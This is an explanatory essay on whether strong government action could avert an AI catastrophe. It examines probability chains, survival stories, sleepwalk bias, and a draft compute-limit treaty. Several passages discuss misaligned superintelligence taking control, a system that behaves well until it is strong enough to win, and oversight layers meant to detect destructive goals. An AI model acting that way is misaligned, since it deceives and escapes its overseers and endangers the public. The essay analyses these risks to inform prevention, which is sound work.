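# Could strong government action avert an AI catastrophe? The argument and its critics

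## What does the argument claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people using them, cause human extinction, a lasting loss of human control, or harm on a comparable scale. Many people who take that possibility seriously expect, or at least hope, that governments will act forcefully enough to prevent it. Some critics think the danger is real but governments are ill-equipped to deal with it. Others think the danger is overstated and that forceful action would therefore be needless or even harmful.

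### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

Most of the fear concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Barnett and Scher (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, outline the reasoning in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. AI companies are openly trying to build systems that outdo people at most cognitive work, and may succeed in the 2020s or 2030s. Competition will push them to let those systems pursue long-term goals with little supervision. Yet nobody can inspect a present-day system and tell what goals its training has produced. Alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend, may take decades. A system more capable than its makers, with goals that conflict with theirs, could take control from them.

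Barnett and Scher regard this as the default outcome of building superintelligence soon, though they refer readers elsewhere for the full case. They also fear that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, that great powers will fight over it, and that an authoritarian regime will use it to make itself permanent. Time could run short because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research to build more capable successors, which then do the same.

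### What counts as a strong response

A strong policy response is binding government action that stops or substantially slows the most dangerous AI development. Voluntary pledges and laws that only require companies to report what they are doing do not qualify. A halt is a legal stop to training AI systems above a set limit. Most proposals express this limit in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Pacing slows progress, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. An agreement between states also needs verification (a way for each party to check that the others are complying) and an exit condition (a test that must be passed before the restriction is lifted).

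Barnett and Scher favour one of the stricter forms of halt. It would apply worldwide, cover both the development and the use of the most advanced systems, and perhaps last decades. It would end once there was "justified confidence that progress can resume without catastrophic risk".

Forceful government involvement is not enough to qualify. Barnett and Scher also describe a national project in which the US government takes charge of AI development and races China to superintelligence. This would be as drastic as any halt, and they rate the risks of losing control of AI, war and lasting authoritarian rule as high. A prediction that says only that governments will "get serious about AI" could come true through such a project.

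### Three claims that people run together

The argument combines a prediction that governments will respond strongly with a conditional claim that a strong response would avert the catastrophe. It often includes a recommendation that governments should respond this way. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has voiced a form of the prediction. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, illustrates the conditional claim. Some supporters of the recommendation have drafted a treaty.

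A person can doubt the prediction that governments will act and still accept the conditional and the recommendation. A doctor can believe that a patient will not quit smoking, that quitting would save him, and that he should quit. Similarly, Barnett and Scher recommend a halt to AI development and think it the most credible way to avoid extinction, but they write that the consensus and political will for one do not now exist. In the meantime, they ask for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments halt development later if they chose to. A government could build that machinery without accepting any particular estimate of the danger.

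The claims are slightly related. If there were no chance of governments acting, urging them to act would waste effort, and a restriction that was only partly followed might be worse than none. But even a small chance may justify the effort when the stakes are this large, and the chance depends partly on how hard people push. Correctly predicting that governments will act wouldn't show that their action would avert a catastrophe. They could pass severe laws that covered the wrong systems, or stop their own companies while a rival state carried on.

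### Six steps

The prediction is reassuring only if the response would be enough to avert a catastrophe. A vote in a parliament would not be enough, because six things must happen.

1. Governments recognise the danger.
2. They want to act on it, in spite of the money and military advantage that AI offers.
3. They choose measures that work.
4. They enforce those measures at home, against companies with strong reasons to find gaps.
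5. They bind rival states to the same limits, with verification good enough that each side believes the other.
6. They hold on until the exit condition is met, possibly through decades and many changes of government.

If each of the six steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Someone can therefore be fairly confident in each step and still have to conclude that the sequence will probably fail. At 90% a step the total is 53%, and at 70% it is 12%. Even odds require about 89% a step. The 80% figure is an illustrative assumption that nobody has measured.

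Some forecasters distrust multiplications of this kind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI threatens extinction, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for an error in such estimates. His example was the election forecaster Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the 2016 Republican nomination into six hurdles and gave him even odds at each. That multiplies to under 2%, but Trump won. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that anyone estimating a later stage must assume every earlier stage has succeeded and update their beliefs accordingly. Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably kept judging the later hurdles by what he believed at the start.

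The same mistake is easy to make with governments, because success at one step makes success at the others more likely. If the US government has recognized the danger, passed a law and enforced it against its own richest companies, something frightening has probably happened, and the Chinese government will have seen it too. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an event, and each step has a 95% chance of success if it happens and a 65% chance if it doesn't. Each step still averages 80%, but the chance that all of them succeed is 74% with the event and 8% without it. That comes to about 41% overall, well above the 26% we would get by treating the steps as independent. Dependence can also lower the overall chance, because a rival may gain more by staying out when the measure is stricter.

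There may also be several routes to success. Barnett and Scher describe one that needs no treaty, in which the great powers threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects and so keep all of them slow, though they doubt it would be stable. If two routes were independent and each had a 26% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 46%. The real gain would be smaller, because all the routes require governments to notice the danger and so are not independent.

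The result also depends on how many steps the argument is divided into. Splitting each of the six steps in two and giving every half 80% lowers the total from 26% to 7%, although nobody has learned anything new about governments. Because people are reluctant to write down a figure like 97%, a longer list nearly always yields a lower answer. The multiplication is still valid if the conditional probabilities are right, and the dispute is over those inputs. The 26% is best read as a warning that general confidence is not enough, and as a reason to ask which step is weakest.

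### A ban as one of four ways to survive

Even a correct probability for the chain would not give the odds of survival, because humanity might survive without a strong response. *AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, treats a ban as one of four ways humanity might survive. The paper starts from an argument with two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive must think one of these premises fails, and ought to be able to say how.

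In the technical plateau story, nobody can build extremely powerful AI systems because the science turns out to be too hard. The money and talent now going into AI make this less likely, and millions of merely human-level systems in charge of the economy and of weapons might be dangerous enough anyway. In cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. In alignment, extremely powerful systems exist but have no goal that leads them to destroy us. They could simply be indifferent to us, although competition for resources and human attempts to control them both make conflict more likely. In oversight, some systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them. Even small risks of failure would add up over a long period.

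Because Cappelen and colleagues are considering a period of a few thousand years, they require a ban to be an equilibrium, an arrangement that no party gains by leaving. They consider three bans, from narrowest to broadest. Governments could permit roughly today's systems and forbid anything stronger, but the line would be fuzzy. They could also forbid machine learning altogether or, at the extreme, outlaw programming languages. For enforcement, Cappelen and colleagues look to treaties like those on chemical weapons, taboos like the one on human cloning, and the specialised chips that large models need, which are scarce and very hard to manufacture.

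They find three difficulties. First, there is no worldwide agreement that AI threatens humanity's existence. They quote Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who said in April 2024 that there was no emergency to point to: "We just have a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in". Second, governments and companies want what powerful AI would bring them, and the more deeply people build AI into their lives and economies, the harder it becomes to turn back. They call the moments when it becomes too hard "points of no return". Third, even if everyone agreed on the danger, AI development would still be a race in which the winner collects the rewards and everybody shares the risk, so a party that stops alone gives up the rewards while its rivals go on creating the danger. These difficulties match the first, second and fifth of the six steps quite closely.

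Cappelen and colleagues see at least three paths to a ban. Governments might reason their way to one, out of conscience or because the people in power see AI as a threat to their own position. Future AI systems might persuade us. Or accidents short of catastrophe might serve as warning shots, showing the danger to people who had doubted it. Such an accident would have to be clearly caused by an AI system and of a kind that engineers could not easily fix. Accidents large enough to force a ban are also less likely than small ones, which change little. Cappelen and colleagues admit that cars kill over a million people a year without being banned, and that no lesson from an accident has yet held back a technology for a thousand years.

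They conclude from this that safety work that prevents accidents may also prevent the ban those accidents would have brought about. In their example, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed, development goes on, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. So they propose "accident leveraging", which means working to turn any accident that does happen into support for a ban.

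In *Automation and its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to accept more accidents for the sake of a ban that may never come. They add that a dangerous system might behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case there would be no warning shot. They would rather rely on anger over lost jobs, which companies cannot dismiss as a glitch. In their replies to critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne deny that they support causing or allowing accidents. They know of no good example of labour unrest that ended in a permanent ban on automation, though they note that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They also argue that unrest in Europe would do little to change AI policy in the United States or China.

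Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics doubts the path of reasoned agreement for a different reason. She argues that the precautionary principle, under which governments avoid policies that are sufficiently likely to cause very serious harm, may not lead them to stop AI development. Each new AI system adds only a little to the total risk and brings clear benefits, so a government that judges systems one at a time will approve every one. A government would stop only if it judged the whole series together, and the principle doesn't specify which approach to take. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a point about politics, but they answer that in theory the principle still requires a ban at some point, because each year of development also makes the later, more dangerous years more likely.

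### What the estimates amount to

Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by treating the four stories as layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it have failed. They multiply the four chances of failure to get the chance of destruction, and repeat the calculation for several imaginary people with different opinions.

| Profile | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
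|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Ban ("cultural plateau") fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrations. The ban fan thinks a ban is more likely to work than any of the other three layers, but still gives it only a 30% chance. The authors defend a more modest claim, that the risk is significant, say at least 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving us. To keep the risk below 5%, alignment and oversight must together work more than 75% of the time when the plateaus fail. The authors think this is a strong thing to believe, given the difficulties they have raised. Their definition of destruction covers extinction, near-extinction and the loss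 of human autonomy. It leaves out a world in which AI systems rule but let people live much as they like, so the figures cover less than an AI catastrophe as defined above.

In the model, a given chance of a ban also cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion, whatever probabilities one assigns to the other layers. If the chance of a ban is 26%, as in the six-step chain, rather than the alignment fan's 20%, the risk falls from 27% with no ban to about 20%. That is a large gain from a policy that will probably fail, and another reason why doubt about the prediction does not settle the recommendation. The paper adds in a footnote that someone choosing a strategy needs the probability of doom given that strategy more than the overall probability.

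The ban in the model lasts for millennia, whereas most halts would end once an exit condition was met. A temporary halt would help mainly by giving researchers time, which the model represents as a higher chance that alignment or oversight succeeds. If the halt raised the alignment fan's estimate of the chance that alignment succeeds from 50% to 70%, the risk would drop from 21.6% to 13%, with no permanent ban.

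Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, argues that the method can overstate the risk because four stories may not cover every way of surviving. For example, many superhuman systems might hold one another in check. He therefore treats the result as an upper bound, and treats the result of the older method, which multiplies the probabilities of the premises in an argument for doom, as a lower bound. Cappelen and colleagues agree in principle but doubt that they have missed much. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues by contrast that for someone with no idea how likely each layer is to hold, the relations between the layers make doom more likely than it first appears. Dung's reasoning also applies to the six steps. If the inputs are right, 26% is a lower bound on the chance that government action succeeds, because the steps cover only one route to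 success.

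## Why expect governments to respond strongly at all?

The optimistic case starts with the first two of the six steps, that governments will recognise the danger and want to act on it. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Sundar Pichai for his "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI destroys human civilisation, and offered his own figure of about 10%. Pichai gave no number, but in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai* he called the underlying risk "actually pretty high" and said he was still optimistic. He argued that if the risk is high, all of humanity will at some point line up to prevent the disaster, and so will make more progress against it. He called this a "self-modulating" aspect of the problem.

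The remark appears twice in the transcript. In the episode's opening clip, the words "that doesn't mean" come just before "I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which could reverse the meaning. Pichai most likely broke off and restarted the sentence, because he goes on to say "but I have a lot of faith in humanity", and the "but" makes sense only if he has just admitted that the risk is high.

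Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column paraphrased Pichai as arguing that the higher the risk gets, the more likely humanity is to rally. He was a little more guarded than that. Just beforehand, he had said that a company can achieve almost anything if everyone in it works towards one goal, but that it is "very tough to organize all of humanity that way". He also never mentioned governments, so reading his remark as a forecast about policy means adding the assumption that humanity would rally through them. That assumption is reasonable, since hardly anyone else can force a company to stop.

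### Sleepwalk bias

Stefan Schubert's *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* (2016) had already offered a general reason to think Pichai might be right. Schubert argues that people who forecast disasters tend to underestimate how hard others will work to avoid them. He calls this error sleepwalk bias, because the forecasters imagine everyone sleepwalking into the disaster. They make it partly because extending a trend is easier than working out how people will react to it. They also confuse predictions, meaning what they would bet on, with warnings about what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning is too pessimistic if it is read as a prediction.

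His examples are Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, forecasts of environmental disaster and resource shortages, and the year-2000 computer bug. In countries such as Britain, governments did much to prevent revolution by extending the vote and regulating factories, though revolutionaries did take power in Russia and China. But it was mostly farmers and engineers who prevented shortages of food and oil. When oil becomes expensive, people can get rich by finding more, so shortages partly correct themselves, but in AI the profits go to the companies that press ahead. The resource cases are therefore weak evidence that governments will restrain those companies.

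The computer bug is harder to interpret. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and the new year brought only minor problems. Quiggin (2005), an Australian economist, argues that the repairs prevented only fairly minor trouble and that organisations wasted most of the money they spent specifically on complying with the new standards. He thinks the evidence by early 1999 already justified "fix on failure", or repairing systems as they broke. In *Y2K*, Quiggin recalls that the consultancy Gartner expected about 30% of the failures to occur before 2000. As 1999 passed without serious incidents, a minority of observers concluded that even countries that had done little would be fine.

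South Korea and Russia did little to prepare for the millennium bug and still escaped serious disruption. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* explains that software patches went out worldwide, so the unprepared benefited from other people's work. Code reviews and preparedness exercises had also shown that an unrepaired bug would have done much more damage. A column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM likewise rejects the claim that the preparations were a waste, but it mocks the pundits who forecast a human disaster without understanding the technology.

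The bug is a good example of sleepwalk bias if the defenders of the repairs are right. On Quiggin's account, the gloomy forecasters misjudged the bug itself, and their view of how people would respond hardly mattered. But even then, governments and companies spent a great deal on a problem few of them understood, which supports the narrow prediction that governments act when frightened. The bug was also an unusually easy case. Everyone knew the date, programmers knew the fault and how to repair it, each organisation protected itself by fixing its own systems, and nobody stood to gain by leaving the fault in.

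All these examples were selected, not sampled representatively. People remember the averted disasters that suit the argument, and nobody would be left to record a disaster that ended civilisation. One commenter on Schubert's essay pointed out that a proper test needs a representative set of past predictions and warnings, which would be hard to assemble. Another offered counterexamples of disasters that people wrongly expected those in charge to prevent, including the First World War, the *Titanic* and the 2008 financial crisis.

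Schubert replied that he claims only that people sleepwalk into disasters less often than forecasters expect. A disaster therefore counts against him only if people had wrongly predicted that someone would prevent it, and the war and the financial crisis may well meet that test. He also calls the bias a *pro tanto* consideration, meaning that it carries some weight but other reasons can outweigh it. People who study existential risk might share the bias, or might have thought about the subject long enough to correct for it, or even to overcorrect. He also warns against easing off in response, because optimistic predictions can be self-defeating too.

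### From past disasters to AI

The argument looks stronger when applied to AI specifically. Luke Muehlhauser (2013) made this case for the sake of discussion in *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?*, using a structure he credits to the researcher Carl Shulman. On this argument, there will probably be visible signs that powerful AI is coming, because new ideas take years to refine and performance in fields such as vision and speech mostly improves smoothly. Leaders who see the signs will probably take safety measures, as they did against asteroids, and their self-interest favours safety more than it does with climate change. Those measures should be good enough, because leaders can find the best experts by simple rules such as looking for Nobel prizes, and early AI systems can help make later ones safe.

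Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did not find this very comforting. He thought that elites often fail to act despite plenty of warning, that AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving without visible signs, and that the measures would probably fall short. In a follow-up post, *Elites and AI*, he answered his own question with "probably not". The weak part of the argument is the step from leaders taking safety measures to those measures working, since even something as minor as a reporting form counts as a safety measure.

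A decade later, Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett of Barnett and Scher) argued in *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) that events had answered much of the doubt about whether governments would notice. He objected that stories about AI catastrophe usually assume an "inattentive humanity". That assumption made sense in the scenario Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2011, where a small team in a basement builds an AI that improves itself beyond human control within weeks or hours, leaving governments nothing to react to beforehand. But companies were publicly releasing ever more capable systems. In 2023 alone, President Biden signed an executive order on AI safety, Britain held an international summit, Congress held a hearing, and leading scientists signed a statement about the risk of extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and its economic effects were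 tiny.

Matthew Barnett expected rules to get stricter as systems grew more capable and the public grew more afraid. He put a 60–90% probability on the claim that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. These might include testing a model in a simulation or examining its internal workings for hidden motives.

Even if he proves right, a law like that might not slow AI development at all. He wasn't predicting a halt and saw no strong evidence that the problem required one. He worried more about governments rushing into badly designed rules, and accepted that aggressive action might barely change the chance of extinction.

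Some of his evidence is also out of date, since President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) writes that worry about AI peaked in 2023–2024, when some of the least sensible voices were the most prominent, and that a backlash followed. By 2025–2026, he says, AI's opportunities rather than its risks were driving many political decisions. He was writing before the events of mid-2026 brought the risks back into politics. Still, the swing he describes is a problem for Pichai, because a risk is self-modulating only if concern rises with the danger, and political concern fell while the systems were becoming more capable.

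### A model of the rally

Even if people respond to the danger, a greater danger doesn't necessarily leave us safer. A simple model shows when it would. The numbers in it are illustrations, and nobody has measured them.

Let p be the underlying risk, the chance of catastrophe if nobody responds. Suppose people respond in proportion to p and remove a share kp of the risk, where k measures how strong the response is. The final risk is p(1 − kp). If k = 1, people remove half of an underlying risk of 0.5, which leaves 0.25, but nine-tenths of an underlying risk of 0.9, which leaves 0.09. The world with the higher underlying risk ends up safer, as in the bolder reading of Pichai's remark.

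With k = 0.5 the result reverses. An underlying risk of 0.5 falls to 0.375, but an underlying risk of 0.9 falls only to 0.495. People in the world with the higher underlying risk have removed 45% of it, but they are still worse off than people in the other world.

The final risk rises with the underlying risk p until p reaches 1/(2k), then falls. When k is 0.5 or less, that turning point is at or above p = 1, so a higher underlying risk never lowers the final risk. A world that starts at 0.9 ends up safer than one that starts at 0.5 only if k is above about 0.71. The response must then be strong and effective enough to remove more than 64% of the 0.9 risk.

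The model also assumes that people react to p, the risk if nobody acts. People who share Pichai's faith in a rally would react instead to r, the risk they expect to remain after it. They would then remove a share kr of the original risk, so r = p(1 − kr), which rearranges to r = p/(1 + kp). With p = 0.5 and k = 1, the final risk is 0.33 instead of 0.25, because people who expect the risk to fall do less to reduce it.

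| Response strength (k) | Underlying risk (p) | Final risk if people react to the underlying risk | Final risk if people react to the risk they expect to remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.495 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.47 |

When people react to the risk they expect to remain, a higher underlying risk always means a higher final risk, however large k is. A response can still reduce the risk a great deal, but cutting it from 0.9 to 0.09 now takes k = 10, whereas k = 1 was enough before.

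A published forecast can have the same effect. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* describes how a high estimate frightens people into action and so turns out too high, while a low one reassures them and turns out too low. Suppose people in the model believe whatever forecast they hear, with p = 0.5 and k = 1. If a forecaster announces 50%, people remove half the risk, leaving 25%. If the forecaster then announces 25%, people relax and the risk rises to 37.5%. One commenter on the post noted that if the outcome varies smoothly with the forecast, at least one forecast will come true even after people have reacted to it. In this example, that forecast is one in three.

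Governments do not always respond gradually to forecasts, though. Suppose a government will order a halt only if the forecast risk is above 30%, and a halt would cut the risk from 50% to 10%. A forecast of 50% would trigger the halt and lower the risk to 10%, while a forecast of 10% would prevent the halt and leave the risk at 50%. Every forecast in between would also be wrong. The post's remedy is to make conditional predictions, with one figure for the risk if governments do nothing and another for the risk if they take a given step. These stay accurate however people react. Some of the disagreement among experts on AI risk might also arise because they assume different government responses without saying so.

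### Each side expects the other to act

Expecting a rescue does more harm when two groups each expect it from the other. MIRI's *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?* (2025) reports that policymakers in Washington often think AI companies have their systems under control, while people in the industry regularly say that regulation will fix the problem. MIRI calls Pichai a "particularly egregious" case, since he runs one of the companies creating the risk that he hopes humanity will rally against. Politicians who say their country must win the AI race may be assuming that engineers will solve the technical problem, because otherwise nobody wins, or they may be picturing a race to build better chatbots. In June 2025 an adviser told MIRI that Congress generally didn't believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence.

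A small change to the model shows how much this could weaken the response. Suppose the underlying risk is 0.5, and each group removes a share of it equal to the risk that group expects. If both groups expect the full 0.5, each halves the risk, leaving 0.125. If each assumes the other will bring the risk down to 0.1, each removes only a tenth, leaving about 0.4.

MIRI's evidence comes from its own meetings, and some politicians do not fit the pattern it describes. *We Are Still Underreacting on AI*, by Pete Buttigieg, calls the choice between safety and danger "a social and political problem" and says it is up to us. Axios reports that when a journalist asked US Vice President JD Vance whether the government could step in to stop an out-of-control AI system, he answered "I don't know", because China might not pause as well. He did not claim that engineers had the problem in hand. The misunderstanding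 MIRI describes should be easier to correct than a real conflict of interest. If the companies told Congress plainly that they could not control what they were building, politicians would find it harder to leave the problem to them.

### A fast and disputed danger

Schubert himself lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, and several of them could apply to AI. A disaster may arrive too fast to react to. People may not see it coming clearly, and he names advanced AI as a possible example. Voters may care more about immediate concerns. Countries may be in conflict, or each may hope that others will do the work of prevention. The problem may also prove technically harder than expected. He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between risks that meet these conditions and risks that don't. If so, they would expect too much sleepwalking when the conditions are absent and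 sometimes too little when they are present, so we can learn little about a case as unusual as AI from an average over past disasters.

Optimists have a decent reply on public attention. Matthew Barnett recounts a disagreement over a scenario by Marius Hobbhahn, in which someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about 1,000 people, and the public forgets it as quickly as an oil spill. Schubert argued that this was implausible because people understand oil spills, whereas this harm would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was becoming more powerful every year. The reply is weaker on speed. If AI systems begin to improve themselves quickly, people may lose control of them before governments can pass a law in response to the first unmistakable sign of danger.

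It accounts even less well for disagreement among experts. Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that there would be no "fire alarm" for human-level AI, no event after which everybody knows that it is time to act and that nobody will look foolish for doing so. However closely AI is watched, there could still be no such alarm, because experts can look at the same system and disagree about what it means. In the first version of the model, people react to the true underlying risk. If that risk is 0.9, but governments listening to divided experts act as though it were 0.2, then with k = 1 they remove only a fifth of it, leaving a final risk of 0.72 instead of 0.09.

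## What would a policy response have to do?

A government that judged the danger correctly would still have to choose a measure that works, the third of the six steps. An AI model's abilities depend on how much computing its developers use to train it, how good their methods are, and how people use the model afterwards, for instance by letting it work longer on each problem. If a law restricts only one of these, developers can make up the difference with the others. Any developers the law doesn't cover can also carry on as before.

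The main proposals would close these gaps to very different degrees. MIRI researchers have drafted a treaty meant to close nearly all of them. A bill in the US Congress would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development, but only in the United States. Amodei wants a law that lets development continue but slows it where he thinks it is most dangerous.

### A treaty to stop AI becoming more capable

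*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out in detail the kind of worldwide halt that Barnett and Scher recommended. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would stop AI systems from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely. The paper defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would begin well short of that, before anyone built a system that could automate AI research.

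Their draft would ban any new training run above 10²⁴ operations. A developer would need the coalition's approval for a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and the coalition's inspectors would monitor it. Runs below 10²² would need no permission.

The upper limit is low compared with the computation used to train recent models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. People could keep using models like these, but nobody could train a new one on that scale. Scher and colleagues set the limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training compute produces a dangerous system, and they think setting it too high would do enormous harm. Negotiators could change both the upper and lower limits.

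The draft would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Running at half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks, so the owner of an unmonitored cluster could secretly carry out a run that required approval. Reaching 10²⁴ operations, enough for a banned run, would take about four years.

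Police and intelligence agencies in the member states would find existing chips, and inspectors would check how their owners used them. If a country or group broke the rules, members would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project. The exit condition is still open to negotiation. It might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, an established consensus that the methods work for superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single globally monitored project to continue development.

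The draft mainly controls training and deliberately lets people keep running existing models, which leaves a large gap. Scher and colleagues accept that this would no longer be enough once somebody had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Governments would then also have to control how people used models, which would require more invasive measures.

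In November 2025 they believed that their plan was technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. A year later there is some evidence of that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Amodei said that models could not yet build their successors without people, but might be able to soon. A halt that began now would therefore probably need tighter rules on using existing models than the draft contains.

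Another gap is that the treaty leaves the chips intact, so a country that left it could start training immediately, giving the others little time to stop it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues chose the more permissive version so that people could keep the benefits of current AI, and they are counting on good verification and firm enforcement to make up for the shorter warning.

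### Why a compute limit wears away

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a dangerous capability that needs 10²⁵ operations today, ten times the limit in the draft treaty, would need about 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and about 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. About five weeks later, it would fall below the limit without anyone breaking a rule.

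If a capability now needs G times the permitted compute, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the limit keeps that capability out of reach for log G ÷ log g years.

| Compute the capability needs today | Efficiency gains of 3x a year | 6x a year | 9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the limit | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.0 years |
| 100 times the limit | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 2.1 years |
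| 1,000 times the limit | 6.3 years | 3.9 years | 3.1 years |

Only the 3x column is based on a measured trend. The 6x rate is an assumption used to show the effect of faster progress. The 9x rate assumes research runs twice as fast, so that two years of 3x gains arrive in one. METR's finding is about the overall progress of one company's models, so it doesn't directly give an efficiency rate. But if AI systems are speeding up research into training methods too, the true rate may now be above 3x.

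Each tenfold cut in the starting limit gains only about 2.1 years at the 3x rate, and rules out more useful work.

Governments could instead lower the limit every year. To keep up with gains of 3x a year, they would have to cut it by two-thirds annually. After 4.2 years the ban would start at 10²² operations, the level at which the draft treaty requires only approval. The cap on unmonitored chips would also have to fall, from 16 to one in about two and a half years. Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to be dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

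Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. If another jump of that size came on the first day of a halt, a capability that had needed ten times the permitted compute would need only about 1.4 times as much. Ordinary gains of 3x a year would cover the rest in under four months. Governments could plan for a steady decline in the compute needed, but they would have little warning of a jump. An entirely different approach to AI, if one worked, might need so little compute that the limit would never apply.

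The 3x figure may be too high for a world under a treaty, because researchers made those gains while they were free to test ideas on larger and larger computers, which a compute limit would prevent. It may also be too low, because it measures only the efficiency of training and leaves out what developers gain by letting a finished model work longer on a problem or by training it further on a narrow task. Either way, a fixed limit alone cannot support a halt meant to last for decades. Even if efficiency grew by 1.5x a year, half the measured trend, a tenfold margin would last less than six years.

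### Restricting research, and what it costs

For this reason the draft treaty also restricts research. Members would ban work that advances general AI systems towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. Developers doing approved training runs could use only methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research, which makes checking more practical. Governments would rely on whistleblowers, intelligence and interviews with researchers. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

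Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". They compare it to existing restrictions on research into nuclear and chemical weapons, and hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. They expect the restrictions within AI to be fairly broad. It would be hard to keep them narrow, because the same discovery can have both harmless and dangerous uses. A method that lets a hospital train a diagnostic model on cheaper chips may also let someone else train a dangerous general model within the legal limit.

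The wider drawbacks they acknowledge are considerable. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections might expose sensitive information, and companies and investors would lose money. Governments could also abuse a system that concentrates computing in monitored buildings and tracks researchers.

Scher and colleagues reply that continuing on the current path carries a much greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might end up controlling the most powerful technology in history. They note that the US government already inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of some nuclear research, and they suggest keeping the new powers narrow and open to scrutiny. Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.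 Someone who thinks it is far away, or impossible, will see only new surveillance with little benefit to justify it.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Of the proposals before any legislature, a US bill comes closest to a halt. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced it as S. 5493 on 23 September 2026, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day.

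According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the ban would cover AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". It would also cover any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The definition is broader than the one Scher and colleagues use, because a system could fall short of human ability in some fields and still be covered.

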